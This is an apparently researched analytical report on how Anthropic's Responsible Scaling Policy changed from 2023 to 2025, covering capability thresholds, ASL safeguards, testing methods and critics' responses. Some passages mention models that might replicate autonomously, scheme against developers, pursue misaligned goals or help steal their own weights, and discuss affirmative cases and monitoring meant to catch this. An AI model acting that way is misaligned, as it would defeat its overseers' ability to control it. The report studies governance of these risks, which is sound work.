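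Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the tester asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, where the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. Both need few resources and are widely known, so anyone who stole the model would probably use them. Anthropic considered it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It added in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that the techniques might have improved performance slightly, and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds.

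In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said it could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. This seems the most serious of the four shortfalls, because the fourfold testing interval was safe only if the buffer was larger than that. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with model size, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

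Anthropic said none of these failures posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its compliance better, and it cited the lessons of the first year as a reason for the 2024 revision.

### The dispute over scaling policies

By then, people had been arguing for a year about whether such policies were a good way to manage risk. METR had proposed that a developer's policy state which dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections the developer needed, how it would catch warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how others could check that it kept its promises.

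In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, defended the approach. He argued that anyone who wants a pause in AI development must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that a scaling policy states this condition explicitly. He also argued that companies would accept strict rules more readily if the rules applied only to future models. Governments could then turn the voluntary promises into law, which he considered a necessary part of the plan.

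Hubinger distinguished tests of whether a model could do something dangerous from tests of whether it would. He thought that careful engineering and extra training made the first kind reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to do the second. In his view, a good policy should therefore state explicitly that the safety tests for the most powerful models were still missing, and researchers could add them once they understood models' internal workings. On this view, leaving the higher levels unfinished accurately reflected the limits of current knowledge. The risk was that the tests would never be added. At the start of 2025, a commenter under his post pointed out that even Anthropic had not yet added ASL-4 requirements.

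Hubinger also thought it mattered little which dangerous capabilities a company tested, because most of them should be highly correlated. If so, a short list of named capabilities could serve as a warning of general danger. He said researchers could check the correlation and change course if he was wrong. The Opus results are weak evidence against a close correlation, since the model improved on one biology test and got worse on others, though poor elicitation might explain the difference.

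Simeon Campos's *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) appeared eleven days after Hubinger's post. Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries and was working on standards for AI. In ordinary risk management, he wrote, an organization decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks until they fall within those limits. He thought tests of dangerous capabilities were useful for monitoring risks afterwards, but could not replace these steps.

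Campos objected most strongly to thresholds without probabilities. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the real world, and he pointed out that a one-in-ten chance would have very different implications from a one-in-a-thousand chance. He made the same objection to METR's example of a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree match a specialist at developing biological weapons. Without a stated limit on the risk, nobody could say whether helping 10% of those people would be acceptable. The objection applies as much to named capabilities as to general levels. Anderson-Samways and colleagues later argued similarly for thresholds that outsiders could verify.

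He also thought that a company could easily miss risks, including those from several capabilities working together, unless it searched for them systematically. He criticized METR for suggesting that a careful developer might continue scaling if less careful rivals were creating greater danger. Every company thinks it is the careful one, he argued, so the exception would destroy the commitment. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version of the exception, the emergency clause in its 2023 policy.

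For comparison, Campos cited American nuclear regulators, who require reactor designs to have an estimated rate of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. But he acknowledged that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models, which makes a precise estimate for a model harder to trust. Campos thought this uncertainty should count against the developer, who has to show that the risk is acceptable. His own figures were informal estimates from forecasters and safety researchers around him, who put the annual chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and up to 5%.

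Critics and supporters of scaling policies agreed that the policies were not enough on their own. A commenter under Campos's post accepted that existing policies were insufficient, but thought they would make better regulation easier to pass later. Campos expected companies to promote weak versions and policymakers to mistake them for adequate protection, with too little time to correct the error. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano wrote that Anthropic's policy meaningfully reduced risk by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely, but he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation.

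### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

While this argument continued, Anthropic's main competitors published frameworks that set thresholds domain by domain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued as a trial version in December 2023, rated models separately for cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy, each on a four-level scale from low to critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In August 2024, METR described what the three companies' policies had in common, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

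The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy looks more like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks than the 2023 version did, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic copied them. In its announcement, Anthropic credited biosafety levels, methods for making safety cases, risk management in other high-consequence industries, and its own experience. It thanked outside groups for their comments without naming them, and did not mention either company. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes other leading companies following Anthropic. In its September 2023 policy, published before either competitor's framework, Anthropic had also planned separate misuse tests for each domain, so it could have arrived at separate thresholds through its own testing.

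## October 2024: thresholds for named capabilities

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy with version 2.0. The new version removed the early thoughts on ASL-4 and the old conditions for ASL-3, and instead set two thresholds, one for help with CBRN weapons and one for the automation of AI research. Both led mainly to ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing the thresholds for ASL-4 when it removed the old description.

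### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

Under the 2023 text, a model that met any one condition for ASL-3 needed every ASL-3 measure. In October 2024, Anthropic split ASL-3 into two standards, one for deployment and one for security. Each capability threshold had its own required safeguards, which could include either standard or both. A model with a dangerous enough capability could also move directly from ASL-2 to ASL-4.

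The term "ASL" now referred only to safeguards, a small change since Anthropic had mostly used it that way already. The policy also separated the safeguards from one another, which mattered more.

Testing starts with a preliminary assessment. A model needs a full assessment if its effective compute has grown fourfold since the last one, or if six months of improvements in prompting, tools and extra training have built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order one at any time. In the full assessment, Anthropic has to do four things:

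- map the most likely and most serious ways someone could cause harm with the capability, and argue that it has left no substantial threat untested;
- run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources can't get useful enough results, using versions of the model without refusal training;
- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

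Anthropic then writes a Capability Report making an affirmative case that the model is far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. If it isn't, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold, even if no test has shown the dangerous ability. Anthropic expected that for some time its models might be too capable for it to rule out that they had crossed a threshold, even though it couldn't show they were close to one.

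Version 2.0 reversed the default by requiring a successful argument to keep a model at ASL-2. Under the 2023 policy, a model stayed there until a test triggered a move to a higher level.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure was possible, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until it met the ASL-3 Security Standard.

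### The weapons threshold

A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The appendix wording is slightly broader, because help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon is enough. A model that could help someone obtain a pathogen but not spread it would meet the appendix wording but perhaps not the main one.

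To judge whether the help is significant, Anthropic compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year to work, but no specialized expertise at the start. Anthropic admitted that this comparison is hard to make in practice, and described it as a way to clarify the concept of significant help.

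Without the fixed date, Anthropic would compare each new model with whatever was online at the time, including older chatbots. Every model might then add only a little and never cross the threshold.

The threshold is narrower than the 2023 misuse condition in one respect. That condition covered a substantial increase in risk from almost any attacker without state backing, so a model that made a trained virologist far more dangerous but didn't help a beginner could have met it. Such a model might not cross the 2024 threshold. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's detailed review, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), thought the weapons threshold was otherwise not really weaker.

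Anthropic acknowledged it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Publishing the list might help attackers, but without it outsiders can't tell what "significantly" means.

Anthropic must apply both ASL-3 standards to a model that crosses the threshold. It reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

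### The AI research threshold

A model crosses the AI research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, as judged by its performance on representative tasks. It also crosses the threshold if it can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, meaning the growth of effective compute.

The word "fully" makes the researcher test demanding. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work but needed a person to notice when an experiment had gone wrong would not pass. Anthropic did not list the representative tasks.

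For the acceleration test, Anthropic gave a number. The test is met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it would have grown in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average by multiplying three yearly growth rates:

| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models | 4.2 times |
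| More efficient algorithms | 2.8 times |
| Improvements made after the main training | 3 times |
| All three together: 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 | about 35 times |

Two years at the average rate of 35-fold a year multiplies effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Effective compute doubles roughly every ten weeks when it grows 35-fold a year, and roughly every five weeks when it grows 1,000-fold a year.

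The last of the three rates was only an informal estimate, and any error in it is squared in the threshold. If improvements after training contributed a factor of 2 a year, the average would be about 24 and the threshold about 550. Stein-Perlman suspected that the estimate of 3 was too high. He also pointed out that nobody can measure effective compute directly. Developers infer it from test results, which is a noisy method.

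He also pointed out that doubling the rate of progress would take more than doubling the speed of research, because a model that speeds up research doesn't necessarily speed up the supply of chips. Better algorithms and later improvements together contributed a factor of 2.8 × 3, or 8.4, a year. If research on them went twice as fast, they would contribute 8.4 × 8.4, or about 71. If the computation used in training kept growing at 4.2 times a year, total growth would then be about 300 times a year, well short of 1,000. To double the overall rate, that research would have to go about 2.7 times as fast, so the threshold is higher than the phrase "two years of progress in one" suggests.

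Measuring growth over the past year also lags behind the current rate if progress is speeding up. By the time Anthropic observes 1,000-fold growth over a year, the current rate is already faster. Anthropic partly allowed for this by including projected growth, but that makes the threshold depend on a forecast.

The number also measures the whole field's progress, while the threshold is meant to measure one model's ability. If rival companies spent far more on chips, the world's leading model could improve 1,000-fold in a year without any help from Anthropic's model. The 2023 criterion about AI as the main source of national security risk had the same weakness.

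Anthropic did not fully specify the required safeguards. A model that crossed this threshold needed at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic expected to require more, especially for a dramatic acceleration: security that could stop states from stealing the weights, and a strong affirmative case about the risk that the model would pursue misaligned goals. Its announcement described the security as "potentially ASL-4 or higher", although no ASL-4 standard existed at the time.

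### The checkpoint and the capabilities without thresholds

Anthropic set a checkpoint below the AI research threshold. A model reaches it when it can carry out alone a wide range of software engineering tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that can't do this can't automate AI research either, so Anthropic could rule out the full threshold by showing that a model had not reached the checkpoint.

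Reaching the checkpoint does not alone require stronger safeguards. Anthropic commits at that point to test for the full threshold, specify the safeguards for AI research in more detail, and consider adding other capabilities to its list, such as autonomous replication. Anthropic also aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 Security Standard by then.

Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations. It said the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks needed investigation and might call for stronger safeguards, but it was reluctant to fix a threshold, partly because similar abilities might be useful for defence. It would test models for this ability either before or after release, and consider restricting access to those with advanced abilities.

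Anthropic also recognized a potential risk from highly persuasive models, which Mowshowitz had asked about in 2023. It left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

### Where the 2023 criteria went

The table follows each danger from the 2023 policy into version 2.0.

| Danger | Condition for ASL-3 in 2023 | Guess at ASL-4 in 2023 | October 2024 | Consequence in 2024 |
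|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse | AI is the main source of national security risk in a major area | Threshold: significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 security and deployment |
| Cyberattacks | Same as above | Same as above | Under assessment, with no threshold | Testing before or after release |
| Autonomous replication | Early signs: half of a set of tasks taking an expert 2–8 hours | Indefinite survival in the real world, unless people make a focused effort to stop it | One possible concern behind a checkpoint for 2–8 hour software tasks | More testing, and an aim to be near ASL-3 security |
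| AI research | None | Stolen weights would be a massive boost to a malicious program | Threshold: automating a junior researcher, or dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-3 security, probably more |

Of the capabilities in the 2023 policy's tentative description of ASL-4, only AI research became a separate threshold in 2024, and the criterion changed. It had concerned what a hostile group could do with stolen weights, but now concerns how fast AI develops, whoever is developing it. Anthropic feared that advances could outpace its ability to assess and address new risks, and thought that automated AI research might also give early warning of automated research in other fields.

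The CBRN threshold replaced the ASL-3 misuse condition. It is much lower than the ASL-4 criterion was, since a model could help a biology graduate make a weapon long before AI became the main source of biological risk. Anthropic did not replace that higher criterion or the one about a model surviving indefinitely in the real world.

Anthropic kept parts of the safeguards it had sketched for ASL-4. For AI research capabilities, it still expected to require protection against theft by states and an affirmative case about a model's aims. Version 2.0 dropped the shutdown procedure triggered by automatic alarms and the external audits of all the ASL-4 measures, although it included plans to audit ASL-3 security.

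Anthropic hadn't yet written thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards, but it promised to add them to the policy. It warned that they might not cover every risk, because it would prioritize capabilities likely to appear early. In the meantime, a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards also needed a follow-up assessment to confirm that it was far enough below the future ASL-4 thresholds.

In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, one reader thought that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. That was partly right, because the explicit deadline had gone. But Anthropic could only deploy a model above an ASL-3 threshold after the follow-up assessment, and it couldn't do that assessment properly without something to compare the model with. The text is less clear about training. One passage makes the follow-up assessment a condition for continuing, while a footnote treats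 the ASL-3 Security Standard as sufficient.

### One model under both versions

A hypothetical model can do most programming jobs that take an expert a full day, but its advice on biology is no better than a textbook's. It passes four of the five autonomy tasks in the 2023 policy. It can't replace a junior researcher, because it loses track of projects that last for weeks.

Under the 2023 policy, four passes out of five trigger the autonomy test. Anthropic then has to pause training unless its ASL-3 security is ready. It could decide the test was too cautious and write a harder one, but the board would have to approve the revised policy before training resumed. Unless the test is replaced, the model counts as ASL-3. Before Anthropic can release it, experts have to spend dozens of hours trying to get the model to help with weapons, even though it can offer little help. Anthropic also has to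 define ASL-4 before training further.

Under version 2.0, the same model reaches the checkpoint and training can continue. Anthropic can easily show that the model is far below the weapons threshold. For AI research, Anthropic can no longer rely on the checkpoint and has to test for the full threshold. If it can show that the model is well short of a junior researcher's abilities, the model stays under ASL-2 safeguards, though Anthropic should be close to finishing its ASL-3 security. If Anthropic can't show this, it has to apply ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment measures.

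A model this good at programming is probably also good at finding flaws in other people's software. Under the 2023 policy, a model was ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. Version 2.0 requires no particular safeguard for the same ability, and Anthropic may test for it after release. The new rules therefore save Anthropic some pointless work on biology, but they also remove a required protection against the misuse this model is best suited for.

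### The case for targeted safeguards

Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the new meaning of "ASL" allowed "more targeted application of safeguards". Elsewhere in the policy, it argued that safeguards should be proportional to risk, so that it could concentrate its strictest measures on the most dangerous models without needlessly slowing work on others.

The first year of testing supports this argument. Anthropic's testers were already setting separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and autonomy, but crossing any of them triggered the same set of safeguards. That was too crude. For example, a model that can speed up AI research is dangerous if a hostile group steals it, but letting ordinary customers use it to debug code might not be, so it could need strong security without elaborate filters on its answers.

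Tying safeguards to named capabilities narrowed what Anthropic had to check. Under the 2023 policy, expert red-teaming of an ASL-3 model had to cover at least CBRN weapons and cybersecurity, regardless of which condition had made the model ASL-3. Under version 2.0, it had to cover only the capability that crossed the threshold. The affirmative case about a model's aims, which the 2023 policy would have required for every ASL-4 model, now applied only to the AI research threshold.

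The switch to named thresholds also makes the list of capabilities more important. Campos had complained in 2023 that companies did not search systematically for risks. Version 2.0 partly addresses this complaint by requiring Anthropic to argue that it has not overlooked a substantial threat. But Anthropic makes that argument separately for each threshold, so a danger outside weapons and AI research could still go unnoticed.

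### Why replication became a checkpoint

Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the replication trigger in 2023 partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication abilities at the level it first considered would not require ASL-3 safeguards.

This fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023, when it thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world and justified the security measures mainly by the danger of theft and misuse. Passing three of five short tasks was at most an early sign of danger.

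Anthropic removed the autonomy trigger at an awkward time, when its models were improving quickly at programming. Its teams had thought that Claude 3 Opus might reach the warning mark for autonomy with a few more months of work. The trigger was also the only one for ASL-3 with a published pass mark. There is no evidence that Anthropic removed it to avoid reaching the threshold. But Anthropic concluded that the old level was harmless without publishing its analysis, so outsiders could not check that conclusion.

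A commenter under Anthropic's own LessWrong post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), found the change unsettling and asked why Anthropic had replaced the safer trigger with a much riskier one. The commenter argued that the ability to self-replicate was already concerning and that the ability to do AI research could be catastrophic. A reply to Stein-Perlman's post also called the new AI research threshold "much higher". Reaching the checkpoint committed Anthropic to more testing, a progress report and more detailed safeguards, though not to a pause, so the commenter under Anthropic's post was wrong to write that it did not commit the company to any particular action.

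Anthropic's explanation also covered only the early signs of replication. The 2023 policy had a separate ASL-4 criterion for models that could survive indefinitely in the real world, a far higher level than the one Anthropic now judged too low. It gave no reason for dropping that criterion, and mentioned full replication only as something the checkpoint might lead to.

Stein-Perlman also noticed that version 2.0 referred only to security, whereas the 2023 term "containment" could also cover a model that tried to copy out its own weights. He wrote that, apart from a brief mention of replication, the new version contained nothing about models that escape, scheme against their developers or need controlling. This is slightly too strong. Anthropic mentioned as a future risk that a system might try to subvert its operators' goals, and it expected an affirmative case about misaligned goals for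 AI research, though it set no test or threshold for either.

### Tests that changed too fast to fix in advance

In 2023 the autonomy test was part of the published policy, so the board had to approve any formal change to it. In version 2.0, Anthropic named the capability and let its staff choose the tests. Anthropic argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

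Anthropic's experience with the five placeholder tasks supports this. But five months earlier, the company had valued predefined results as a protection against commercial pressure, and it did not explain in the changelog what would replace them.

The strongest criticism came from a member of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In a post quoted in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the critic wrote that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions, which would be easier to shift as models improved. As an example, the post compared the old 50% pass mark for replication with the new wording about junior researchers. The critic had expected the policy to become more specific as the company learned more.

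The precision of the old threshold is open to dispute. Stein-Perlman at first read it as fixed and accused Anthropic of misdescribing it, but he withdrew the accusation after another commenter went through the text. That commenter read the threshold as applying to a whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, with the five tasks in the appendix as only a sample.

A model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would still pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen ones about a third of the time, so a score below 50% could not reliably show that a model was below the threshold. SaferAI's example also compared tests of two different abilities. Even so, outsiders could check whether a model had passed three tasks out of five, but they could not check "representative tasks" that Anthropic hadn't published.

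The commenter who had objected to the change on replication also complained that the condition for stronger safeguards now depended on the judgment of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had just become Responsible Scaling Officer. The commenter added that Amodei had a huge incentive to release models. Another reader replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the two men could only accept or reject a case their staff had already made. The first commenter accepted both points and retracted that part of the criticism, but still thought the old conditions had at least aimed to depend on the results of specific tests. The commenter suspected that Anthropic had been judging the risk informally all along and had now written that practice into its policy.

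Version 2.0 clearly weakened oversight in one respect. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could set aside a triggered test only with the board's approval. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board can object, but Anthropic no longer needs its approval.

Anthropic loosened its testing methods for similar reasons. It dropped the 1% elicitation budget and the sixfold buffer because specific methods could become outdated and the science was not mature enough for confident predictions about buffers. Instead of using a fixed budget, testers would try to match a realistic attacker's efforts. This is arguably better, since a thief would not stop at 1% of the training cost, but it is harder to verify. An Anthropic researcher who had worked on the revision conceded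 in the discussion that earlier tests had significantly under-elicited the models' capabilities, but maintained that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter.

Anthropic had also doubled the interval between tests, from three months to six. It estimated that improvements after training amount to a factor of 3 a year, which is about 1.7 in six months, compared with 1.3 in three. The fourfold rule measures gains in the underlying pretrained model separately, so a model could improve by almost 4 × 1.7, or nearly seven times, before a full assessment came due. That is more than the sixfold buffer Anthropic had just dropped.

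Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being. He was more bothered that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. If it checked every two months, it might check at five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not check again until seven and a half. The Anthropic researcher took the text to mean at least one full assessment every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention, but wanted a commitment he could quote when comparing companies.

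### Vaguer safeguards and the question of audits

Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 safeguards to specify the results they must achieve. Version 2.0 replaced a minimum number of hours of expert attacks with a requirement for evidence that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. It doesn't specify how long the attacks must last or what score counts as a pass. Anthropic reasoned that the right pass mark would depend on other protections, such as how quickly it could detect and fix a new way around its filters.

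Anthropic made a similar change to its security requirements, replacing a list of technical measures with a statement of whom it had to defend against. This covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, but not state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post objected that this was too vague to count as a commitment, and noted that Anthropic had never published the fuller list of measures it promised in 2023. Another replied that the new text was clearer about which threats the company had to defend against, which mattered most. The first commenter was persuaded, and accepted that promises to use particular measures could waste resources when nobody yet knew which would work best.

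On the day it released the policy, Anthropic separately published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards. For deployment, it planned four layers: control over who gets access, filters that check questions and answers as they appear, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and quick fixes when someone finds a way around the safeguards. Stein-Perlman welcomed this, arguing that a company that won't commit to specific measures should at least share its plans.

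He still thought the policy failed Bowman's test, which was that a policy should work even for a developer run by sceptics. With fewer fixed rules, more depended on the procedure, which was little more than a decision by two executives. He wanted strong outside audits. Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether its conclusions were right.

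A participant writing for Anthropic replied that no outside body could yet perform such an audit, so its absence did not show a lack of ambition. A commenter from METR then wrote that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But the commenter added that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that it would be misleading to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could, for instance, review a company's testing plan or place an observer inside the company, both of which take much less work than running a full set of tests.

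### When a rival crosses a threshold first

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower any of the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

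The 2023 emergency clause covered only extreme situations and required consultation with governments. The new exception could apply to an ordinary competitor, so it is closer to the exception Campos had criticized METR for suggesting.

Stein-Perlman accepted the idea behind the footnote but not its reasoning. He distinguished a developer that lowered its safeguards to stay behind a reckless leader from one that lowered them to win the race. A developer trying to win might add a great deal of risk and still believe that the world was safer with it in front, so adding little risk would be the wrong justification for lowering its safeguards. He also wanted Anthropic to plan a much louder warning, for example by publishing how many deaths a year it expected its systems to cause.

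## March 2025: thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards and the end of a promise

In October 2024, Anthropic promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards to its policy. It did so in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025 and was the first version with thresholds requiring more than ASL-3 protection. In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its older promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below.

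### Four numbered thresholds

Version 2.1 has two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams | Anthropic expects to require the ASL-4 deployment and security standards |
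| AI R&D-4 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security standard, plus an affirmative case about misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least the ASL-4 security standard; Anthropic also expects to require an affirmative case |

CBRN-3 is the weapons threshold from October 2024 under a new name. CBRN-4, which was new, concerns governments that already have scientists and a budget, while CBRN-3 concerns people who start without expertise. Anthropic gave three examples of the help CBRN-4 covers: designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under a working definition in an appendix, a model crosses CBRN-4 if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to the abilities of a world-class,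 state-backed bioweapons team.

The working definition is probably easier to test, since young biologists are easier for Anthropic to recruit than a state weapons program. But it covers less than the general wording, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes only weaker teams catching up, so it might not cover a model that helped a world-class team design a new kind of weapon. And Anthropic gave no baseline or time limit for CBRN-4, though it had given both for CBRN-3.

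CBRN-4 filled a gap in the reasoning behind ASL-3. The ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic. The company justified this exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not make such programs meaningfully more dangerous. Until March 2025, the policy had no threshold for that testing.

Anthropic split the single research threshold from October 2024 into two. The acceleration threshold kept the figure of about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year. For the researcher threshold, Anthropic had written in October that it would assess the ability by "performance on representative tasks", but version 2.1 gives no method.

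The split also changed the safeguards. In October, Anthropic had expected automated research to need protection against theft by states, especially if it dramatically accelerated progress. Under version 2.1, a model that can replace a junior researcher needs only ASL-3 security. Anthropic could meet that standard and still lose the model to a determined state, which could then run many copies of it. Anthropic also made the affirmative case a firm requirement at this level, where before it had only expected to need one. The changelog says that Anthropic "provided additional detail" on the safeguards, but does not mention the lower expectation for security.

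### What the numbers mean

Anthropic did not explain its numbering. The weapons thresholds have the same numbers as the safeguards they require, but the research thresholds are numbered one higher. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 security. Most likely, each number marks the point where the standard one level down may no longer be enough. At AI R&D-4, ASL-3 security is not enough without an affirmative case, and Anthropic thought that even ASL-4 security might not be enough at AI R&D-5.

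A model can therefore pass a threshold numbered 4 in one domain but not in the other, so the numbers do not rank whole models. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work but knew little biology would pass AI R&D-4 and neither weapons threshold. Anthropic would have to secure its weights to the ASL-3 standard and write the affirmative case, but could sell access to it without the ASL-3 deployment measures. A model that could give a state program expert help with pathogens but couldn't manage a machine learning project would pass CBRN-4 and neither research threshold. Anthropic expects to need both ASL-4 standards for such a model, but would not have to argue that the model's own goals are safe.

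A model could pass AI R&D-5 without passing AI R&D-4. For example, a model that was very good at inventing training methods but needed people to run the experiments might greatly speed up progress without fully replacing anyone.

Neither research threshold requires a stronger deployment standard, even though those standards also cover use by Anthropic's own staff. The omission is significant at AI R&D-5, because a company with such a model would have strong reasons to use it heavily in its own research. At AI R&D-4, a company that already had ASL-3 security would need to add only the affirmative case.

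### The missing ASL-4 standard

In the entry for CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote that it planned to say more about the ASL-4 standards "in a future update". The only detail it gave, in the entry for AI R&D-5, was that ASL-4 security would protect the weights against theft by states.

The 2023 sketch contained much more, including examples of security measures and a requirement to resist theft even if employees and the model itself helped the thief. In version 2.1, Anthropic committed to improving its protections against insiders as part of its ASL-4 preparations, but did not say by how much. Version 2.1 also did not bring back the sketch's automatic shutdown procedure or external audits.

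The affirmative case changed more. Anthropic had already tied it to AI research instead of to every ASL-4 model, and under version 2.1 it could apply to a model that needed only ASL-3 security. Anthropic might therefore have to make the case earlier, but a model that crossed only the CBRN-4 threshold would not require one. In 2023, the case had to show that models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Version 2.1 instead required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic could therefore admit that a model might sometimes pursue its own goals, and argue that monitoring would catch it.

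In version 2.1, Anthropic committed to supplying the missing details of the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. But in 2023 it had estimated that ASL-4 security would take several years of planning, so a description that arrived just before training would come far too late to guide that work.

Anthropic never issued the promised update. Version 2.2, issued six weeks later, repeated the sentence about a future update. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped planning around higher safety levels. For help with novel chemical and biological weapons, the nearest equivalent to CBRN-4, it promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses. Anthropic may have drafted an ASL-4 standard internally, but it never published one in the policy.

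### How the promise changed

| Version | What Anthropic would define | When | How it disclosed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-4 capabilities and tests for warning signs; then the same for ASL-5, and so on | Before training any further a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests | Original text |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Capability thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards | No explicit date, but in time to assess a model above an ASL-3 threshold before release | Not in the changelog |
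| 2.1, March 2025 | Any further thresholds for which the new safeguards would be too weak | While upgrading a model's safeguards | In the changelog, but not in the summary on its website |

In 2023 the promise to define ASL-4 was part of the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic listed it as one of three containment measures to complete before training an ASL-3 model, along with securing the weights and limiting access to its training methods. A company that had not defined ASL-4 would therefore not have met the ASL-3 standard, however good its security was.

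The October 2024 wording was weaker. Anthropic wrote only that it was "currently working on defining" further thresholds. It no longer promised to define the tests in advance, and it dropped the general rule that would have required it to define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model.

The changelog for that version has eleven headed entries, none of which mentions this change. Anthropic described them only as the most notable changes, but in the same document it committed to recording "any differences" from the previous version in a changelog. By that standard, the omission was a fairly serious failure of disclosure, given how prominent the dropped promise had been.

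Anthropic acknowledged in the March 2025 changelog that it had decided "not to maintain a commitment" to have the tests for the next level ready when it developed models at the current one, which includes the promise about ASL-4. The wording suggests that Anthropic thought the promise was still in force under version 2.0, although that version no longer contained it.

Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" on its website's page of policy updates. It summarized the new thresholds and a new commitment to review them, but did not mention that it had withdrawn the old commitment.

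### Whether thresholds come in levels

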